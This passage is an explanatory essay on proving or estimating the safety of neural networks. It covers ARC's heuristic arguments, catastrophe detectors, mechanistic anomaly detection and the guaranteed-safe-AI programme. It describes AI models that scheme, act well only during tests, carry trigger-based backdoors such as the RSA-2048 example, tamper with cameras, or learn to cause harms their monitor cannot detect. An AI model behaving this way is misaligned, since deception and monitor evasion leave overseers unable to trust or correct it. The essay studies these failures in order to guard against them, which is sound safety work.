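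The two kinds of explanation can also support each other. A compact proof needs a machine-readable interpretation, but a human-readable summary could help people decide what to prove. The disagreement is over whether a guarantee should wait until people understand the network. ARC holds that it need not, and its case is strongest for questions that are easy to state, such as how often a network gets a sum wrong. So far ARC has fully explained only the smallest networks in its AlgZoo collection, and people can follow those explanations too, so nobody has yet seen a machine-readable explanation succeed where human understanding fails.

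### What interpretability adds without a guarantee

An unproven interpretation can make testing more efficient. Suppose an analysis suggests that a network can fail only on a certain 1% of inputs. By the 3/N rule, a million tests without a failure, drawn from the full distribution, bound the failure rate at three in a million. If the tests are all drawn from the suspect 1% instead, the same bound applies to the failure rate within that group, so the overall rate is at most three in 100 million. This tighter bound holds only if the network never fails on the other 99%, so a cautious tester would also run some tests there.

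Interpretability can also uncover behaviour that ordinary testing misses. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights March 25* describes an exercise in which teams had to discover a goal that researchers had hidden in a model. The team that could only prompt the model failed. In a later comparison of eight techniques, searching the training data and examining sparse autoencoder features worked best. The exercise may have been easier than a real case, because the researchers had taught the model its goal through purpose-written documents, which left clear evidence of it.

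Some guarantees do not need interpretability, but they are limited in scope. The regret bound for very wide networks covers only a network that keeps training, and the compression bounds for language models apply only to inputs like those in the sample.

A compact proof needs an interpretation of the network unless the network is small enough to check every input, but no person would have to read that interpretation. ARC's estimates need no interpretation for random networks, but for trained networks, they need advice about the structure that training added. In models trained on internet text, part of that structure reflects facts about the world.

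## Real data and harms without a formal definition

All three routes need a stated source of inputs and a stated way to score outputs. Toy networks come with exact versions of both, and a regret bound takes them from its hypothesis class and its loss, but a deployed language model has neither. Its inputs depend on what people type, what web pages contain and what its tools return, and they can change in response to the model itself. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car whose safety record may stop being a good guide once human drivers get used to the car and drive more aggressively around it. The outcomes that matter most, such as harm to a user, have no agreed mathematical definition.

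### Brute facts and suspicious ones

The language model GPT-2 predicts "Obama" after the word "Barack" because a man of that name became president and many documents mention him. Matolcsi calls such facts empirical regularities. An explanation of the network can only state them, because nothing in the weights explains them. In 2025, Matolcsi thought this was the main reason ARC's project was likely to fail.

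However, "the model behaves well when asked to" is also a regularity in the data. If we could accept this regularity as a brute fact, the explanation would be one line long and would be the same for an honest model as for one that behaves well only during tests.

ARC's plan at the time had no rule for telling the two kinds of fact apart. The explaining algorithm would start with the easiest and most important things, and ARC hoped it would cover everything that could hide deception before it ran out of compute.

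Matolcsi calls the division of this budget "capacity allocation". The worry about the chess network's rule for queens also applies to facts about the world. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has no theory connecting them. By most standards, an explanation that derives both facts from gravity is better than one that lists them separately. An algorithm rewarded for finding such connections could spend its whole budget rediscovering Newton's physics, which the model never used. Without that reward, the algorithm might stop at "behaves well when asked to" when explaining a deceptive model, although it should find the two simpler facts that the model seeks power and that good behaviour in tests helps it get power.

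Restricting the search to the model's own reasoning would not solve this. Matolcsi expects the reasoning to be hard to separate from the model's knowledge of the world, and to have unexplained quirks, as human psychology does.

Mark Xu, one of the main architects of ARC's agenda, replied that gradient descent already makes this kind of choice. A network has too few weights to memorise separately that apples fall, that pears fall and so on, so training finds a general rule. The network memorises "Obama" after "Barack" because no rule would help. A well-designed loss for explanations should treat the facts that the network memorises as basic. The explanation would not treat good behaviour that results from deception as basic, because the model computes the deception.

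Matolcsi was not persuaded. Training only has to find whatever improves performance, but the explanation has to cover scheming even where scheming doesn't improve performance, and leave out countless other details that don't improve it either.

Jacob Hilton first suggested a more limited goal, a formal framework for heuristic arguments that works convincingly on neural networks. After further discussion, Hilton agreed that no realistic alignment application can avoid empirical regularities, because any model that poses a serious risk will have learned from real data. The one possible exception was estimating rare failures when the inputs and the catastrophe are both formally defined, but Hilton did not find it compelling. Hilton still expected the problem to become easier once ARC had a working notion of explanation.

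### Christiano's dividing line

Christiano's 2026 reply in the same discussion is clearer about what counts as an empirical regularity. ARC now intends to explain all the structure inside a network, so only facts about an unknown data source count. The explanation should use the simplest set of these facts from which the model's performance follows.

Counting bits shows how this separates the two examples. Naming "Barack" and "Obama" takes about 31 bits if the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and each name is one token. Stating "this model behaves well on all these inputs" as a fact about the data takes far more, because the statement has to specify the model, which may have a trillion weights. A data source with this property built in would have to draw documents at random and discard any on which this particular model misbehaves. Christiano argues that no machine learning system would adopt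 such a complicated hypothesis. The explanation therefore has to derive the good behaviour from simpler facts and the model's internal workings, and a deceptive computation would appear in those workings.

ARC would learn facts about the data by gradient descent, using a loss that rewards accurate predictions. It would still have to choose which facts to learn. Christiano wants roughly those that the model has learned, and argues that learning whatever helps predict the model's loss should capture at least these.

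Some of the facts concern tools, such as "when the model types an expression into the calculator, the result is accurate". An estimate that uses this fact holds only while the fact is true. The rigged calculator that gave Claude Opus 4.6 the answer 492 would invalidate the estimate, no matter how good the analysis of the model was.

No experiment has tested any of this. Christiano feels fairly confident about it, but says it is not ARC's main focus. If ARC fails, he expects it to fail even on networks in fully defined settings, such as a Python interpreter.

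### Sampling the world but not the model

Winer defends the same division and accepts learning about the data source from samples, as long as the analysis of the model is mechanistic. No analysis of a model's weights can show how often people ask for help with homework and how often for relationship advice, so those frequencies have to be measured. ARC avoids sampling a model's behaviour because training has optimised the weights to look good to people, and possibly to fool them. That concern doesn't apply to the facts of nature, which nobody has optimised in this way.

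In Winer's simplest case, each input is a single number drawn from a Gaussian with a known variance and an unknown mean. Given T samples, one can estimate the average of a function f by running f on every sample, or by using the samples only to estimate the mean and then calculating the average of f over the resulting Gaussian. The squared error shrinks as 1/T either way, but the second method has a smaller constant.

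The advantage is largest for rare events. Suppose the input is Gaussian with true mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and f is 1 when the input exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. With 10,000 samples, the estimated mean is typically off by 1/√10,000 = 0.01. This changes the estimated probability by about 0.01 times the height of the Gaussian curve at the threshold.

| Threshold | True probability | Typical error when f runs on the samples | Typical error when the samples only supply the mean |
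|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 2.3% of the true value | 1.5% |
| 3 | 0.135% | 27% | 3.3% |
| 5 | 0.000029% | about 1,900% | 5.2% |

For a threshold of 5, the first method will almost always return 0, while the second is accurate to about a twentieth.

However, this accuracy depends on the source being Gaussian. Suppose one input in a million comes from another source and always exceeds 5. The true probability is then about 4.5 times the estimate, and the 10,000 samples have a 99% chance of including no such input. The method replaces the assumption that unseen behaviour resembles seen behaviour with a similar assumption about the inputs. Winer acknowledges that some prior assumption about the source is probably necessary, and suggests richer ones, such as Gaussian noise passed through a generative network. ARC has spent very little time on these problems, though Winer now considers them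 bounded technical questions.

Some inputs also come from people who are trying to cause a failure. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* notes that users may search for such inputs with more resources than the developer's testers had. The assumption that nobody has optimised the data against the model is false for these inputs.

Correlations in the data are another obstacle. Matolcsi imagines a model that behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind all at once. Each property appears in two of 10,000 sampled prompts. If the properties are independent, all three occur together in one prompt in 125 billion. If they always occur together, they do so in one prompt in 5,000, which is 25 million times as often. The correlation is a fact about what people write, so even a perfect analysis of the model might not reveal it.

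ARC answers that an estimate only needs to reflect what the model has learned about such correlations. A model that attacks only after receiving a signal presumably contains some information about how often the signal will come. Matolcsi finds this standard reasonable but of little use against accidental misbehaviour, because there is no reason for a model to contain information about how often people will happen to trigger that misbehaviour.

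Developers could instead use artificial inputs. An attacker would design distributions on which the estimated failure rate is high, and developers would train the model to lower it. The estimate would then guide training rather than forecast failures. This might work well for many failures, but Matolcsi repeats an example from Christiano where it does not. In the example, a model behaves well until its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a challenge. If the attacker's distribution contained random guesses at the factors, the right ones would appear less than once in 10³⁰⁰ inputs, far too rarely to affect training. But once someone published the factors, they could appear in the model's inputs every day.

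### A detector in place of a definition

Defining the bad outcome is at least as hard. Dalrymple and colleagues consider the rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm depends on many facts about the world and the person who follows it. Developers could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes is harmful, but they would need a reliable way to read its beliefs. People also disagree about what counts as harm in borderline cases.

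ARC's proposed substitute is a catastrophe detector, C, which examines the output of a model M and returns 1 if the output would cause a catastrophe. The quantity to estimate is then

P[C(M(x)) = 1], with x drawn from D

C can itself be a neural network. C and M then form one larger network, and ARC's methods for estimating rare outputs apply to it.

ARC's default plan is to build C from a weaker model that people trust. This model would have more time than M, and could run experiments and question M about each part of a proposed action. It would flag anything it did not understand. It would be too slow to check every output during deployment. In some emergencies, blocking an output could also be catastrophic because no safe alternative exists.

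The resulting guarantee is only as good as C. Let q be the rate of real catastrophes, r the probability that C recognises one, and a the rate of false alarms. When q is small, the flagged rate is about

qr + a

Suppose a deceptive model causes a catastrophe on one input in 1,000, and C detects only one in a million of these catastrophes, so qr is 10⁻⁹. If a is 10⁻¹², the deceptive model's flagged rate is about 1,000 times that of a harmless model, and a good enough estimator would expose it. This is why ARC can hope to use a weak detector, even one that catches a skilled deceiver once in a trillion times. But if a is 10⁻⁶, the deceptive model's flagged rate is only 0.1% higher than the harmless model's. If C can never detect a certain kind of catastrophe, those catastrophes add nothing to the flagged rate, however common they are.

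Training M to lower the flagged rate has the same weakness as training against any other monitor, because M may just learn to cause catastrophes that C cannot recognise. ARC has not prioritised building better detectors, because it thinks the estimation part of the plan is more likely to fail.

A generative network G could make the inputs formal as well. G would turn a list of random Gaussian numbers, z, into a realistic document, and the quantity would become

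P[C(M(G(z))) = 1]

Every part of this expression has an exact definition. But G learned to write documents from real data, so the problem of empirical regularities now arises inside G. An explanation of the whole system has to account for why G writes "Obama" after "Barack", and could use up its budget on the causes of everything G has learned. One reader replied to Matolcsi that if explaining a model takes few resources beyond those needed to train it, developers can explain G too. They agreed, however, that this still requires a way to explain models trained on real data.

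The guarantee would also cover only the documents that G produces, so it would miss the 2032 branch if G almost never produces a document from that year.

### Good results for unusual reasons

Mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to work without a definition of harm. In the example from ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, cameras film a diamond in a vault, and a machine learning system predicts what they will show. (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it has worked out.) The cameras show the same picture whether the diamond is safe or someone has tampered with the cameras. But the computation behind the prediction should differ between the two cases, and a detector could look for that difference.

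Neyman (2023), in *Heuristic Arguments*, describes the procedure:

1. Collect inputs on which the model is known to do what people want.
2. Find a heuristic argument for why it scores well on them. The argument will refer to certain features of the activations, such as the product of three of them.
3. When the model scores well on a new input, try to predict that score from the same features.
4. If the features are not enough to predict it, flag the input, because the model has probably succeeded for a different reason.

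A simpler method would flag any unusual activations, but it could miss the difference that matters. For example, any two of three activations may look unrelated on the trusted inputs even though the product of all three is constant, as it was for the six neurons whose product was always 1. If a new input changes the product, an explanation that uses the product detects the change, but a method that checks only averages and correlations does not.

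Winer writes that a working version would solve both deceptive alignment, in which a model pretends to share its developers' aims, and reward hacking, in which it gets high scores in unintended ways. ARC also hoped to use the method to repair catastrophe detectors, by distinguishing actions that look harmless because they are harmless from actions that M chose because they look harmless.

The main objection is that harmless situations can be unusual too. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025), Matolcsi imagines a thief who sends a swarm of tiny robots into the vault, and an AI guard that builds its own swarm to shoot them down. The diamond is safe, but for a reason that never occurred in the trusted examples. If one input in 1,000 is new but harmless and one in a million involves tampering, a detector that flags both raises about 1,000 false alarms for every real one. Matolcsi thinks even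 an unfamiliar type of drill might set off the detector. Others at ARC expected false alarms only in stranger cases, but they could not settle the question without an algorithm to test.

A broader definition of "the usual reason" causes the opposite error. A scheming model may behave well during training and attack later for the same reason, which is that both help it to gain power. Under this definition, the attack happens for the usual reason, so it isn't anomalous. But explanations that refer to goals are hard to avoid. Most shoppers expect to find food on the shelves because they trust competent staff to put it there, and know nothing about the suppliers. In the vault, "a competent AI is trying to make the cameras show a diamond" explains honest protection and tampering equally well.

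ARC's proposed repair relies on incomplete tampering leaving contradictions. If an AI has tampered with two cameras and someone removes half of its actions from the plan, one camera may show the diamond and the other an empty vault. If someone removes half of an honest guard's actions, the thief may succeed, but the cameras will still agree. The test fails if the thief is also trying to tamper with the cameras, because a guard that does half its job protects only some of them. The cameras then contradict each other, and the honest guard appears to have tampered with them. ARC acknowledges this weakness, and Matolcsi knew of no solution.

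ARC also studied an easier version of the problem, in which a slow, trusted model supplies the right answers and an anomaly is defined exactly, as an input where a fast, untrusted model disagrees with it. The detector has to notice these disagreements without running the slow model. Matolcsi doubts that even this is feasible in general. For example, the trusted model might play chess by searching every possible continuation, while the fast one uses a neural network. They often choose the same move, but they may have no matching internal parts that explain why.

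Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested simpler detectors in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for “Quirky” Language Models*. The detectors used models' internal features to flag inputs that differed substantially from the training environment. Detectors worked well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. The researchers think such methods may help when the stakes are low, but that high-stakes use probably requires advances in both detection and evaluation.

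By June 2026, ARC had mostly set the idea aside. According to Winer, nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and Winer cannot explain how it would work, although many colleagues remain optimistic.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose writing down the missing definitions. Their "guaranteed safe AI" has three components, each of which can be weak or strong. A world model describes what the AI's outputs would cause, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

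| Component | A weak version | A very strong version |
|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | A model with a proof that it correctly simplifies the laws of physics |
| Safety specification | A rule in ordinary language that an opaque AI interprets | A formal statement of everything people might want in any context |
| Verifier | Improvised tests | A proven upper limit on the probability of failure |

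This approach doesn't need interpretability, because the verifier can check each proposed output instead of the network that produced it. A power grid controller could remain opaque if every command had to pass the check first. The guarantee then depends on the accuracy of the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that provably meets the specification in the model should meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ over n steps. For 1,000 steps and an ε of one in 1,000, this lower bound is about 37%.

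Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that such proofs concern only simplified representations of the world. Engineers on the Perseverance mission to Mars could verify that the landing software matched its design, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed. Dickson also expects guarantees to last only for short periods.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Nora Ammann, a co-author of the original proposal, replies that a world model can be true without being exact. For example, a model can put an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature without predicting its value. The model must allow everything that can really happen, but it may also allow things that cannot. As in infra-Bayesianism, it can leave open which of many probability distributions is the right one. A monitor can compare the model's predictions with events and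 hand control to a simpler backup system when they disagree. The main system then needs only a proof that the backup could still recover after the next few steps, so guarantees that cover a short period can be useful.

The reply is convincing for temperatures, but less so for people. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks how anyone would build such a model of human psychology, or specify that an AI must not exploit it. A model that allows any reaction to any message is certainly sound, but every message might then lead to disaster, so the verifier can't approve any. For it to approve some, the model has to rule out certain reactions, and nobody knows how to prove that those reactions won't occur. Another comment calls the claim that useful models of this kind are feasible "risible".

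Dalrymple and colleagues argue that an AI that could reliably carry out complicated plans would show that accurate enough world models are possible. But such a model might exist only inside the AI, where nobody could inspect it. They concede that models of human behaviour may have to trade accuracy against interpretability. They also point out that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that theirs at least states them.

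The proposal's largest practical test is Safeguarded AI, a programme that the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began in 2024. It aimed to show that AI could work under mathematical guarantees in safety-critical industries, and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind verified gatekeepers. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general AI models had improved faster than expected, so training specialised ones for the programme was no longer worthwhile. Ammann, who now directs the programme, reported in *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026) that it had moved the £18 million set aside for that training to software tools for modelling and proof. Ammann also judged timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before.

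Its first applications are in cybersecurity, where Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration is a formally verified firewall. In an earlier US military programme, verified software components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. AI may now make such proofs much less work. Engineers can write down which connections a firewall should allow, but neither the tools nor the AI systems that use them supply a comparable definition of harmful advice.
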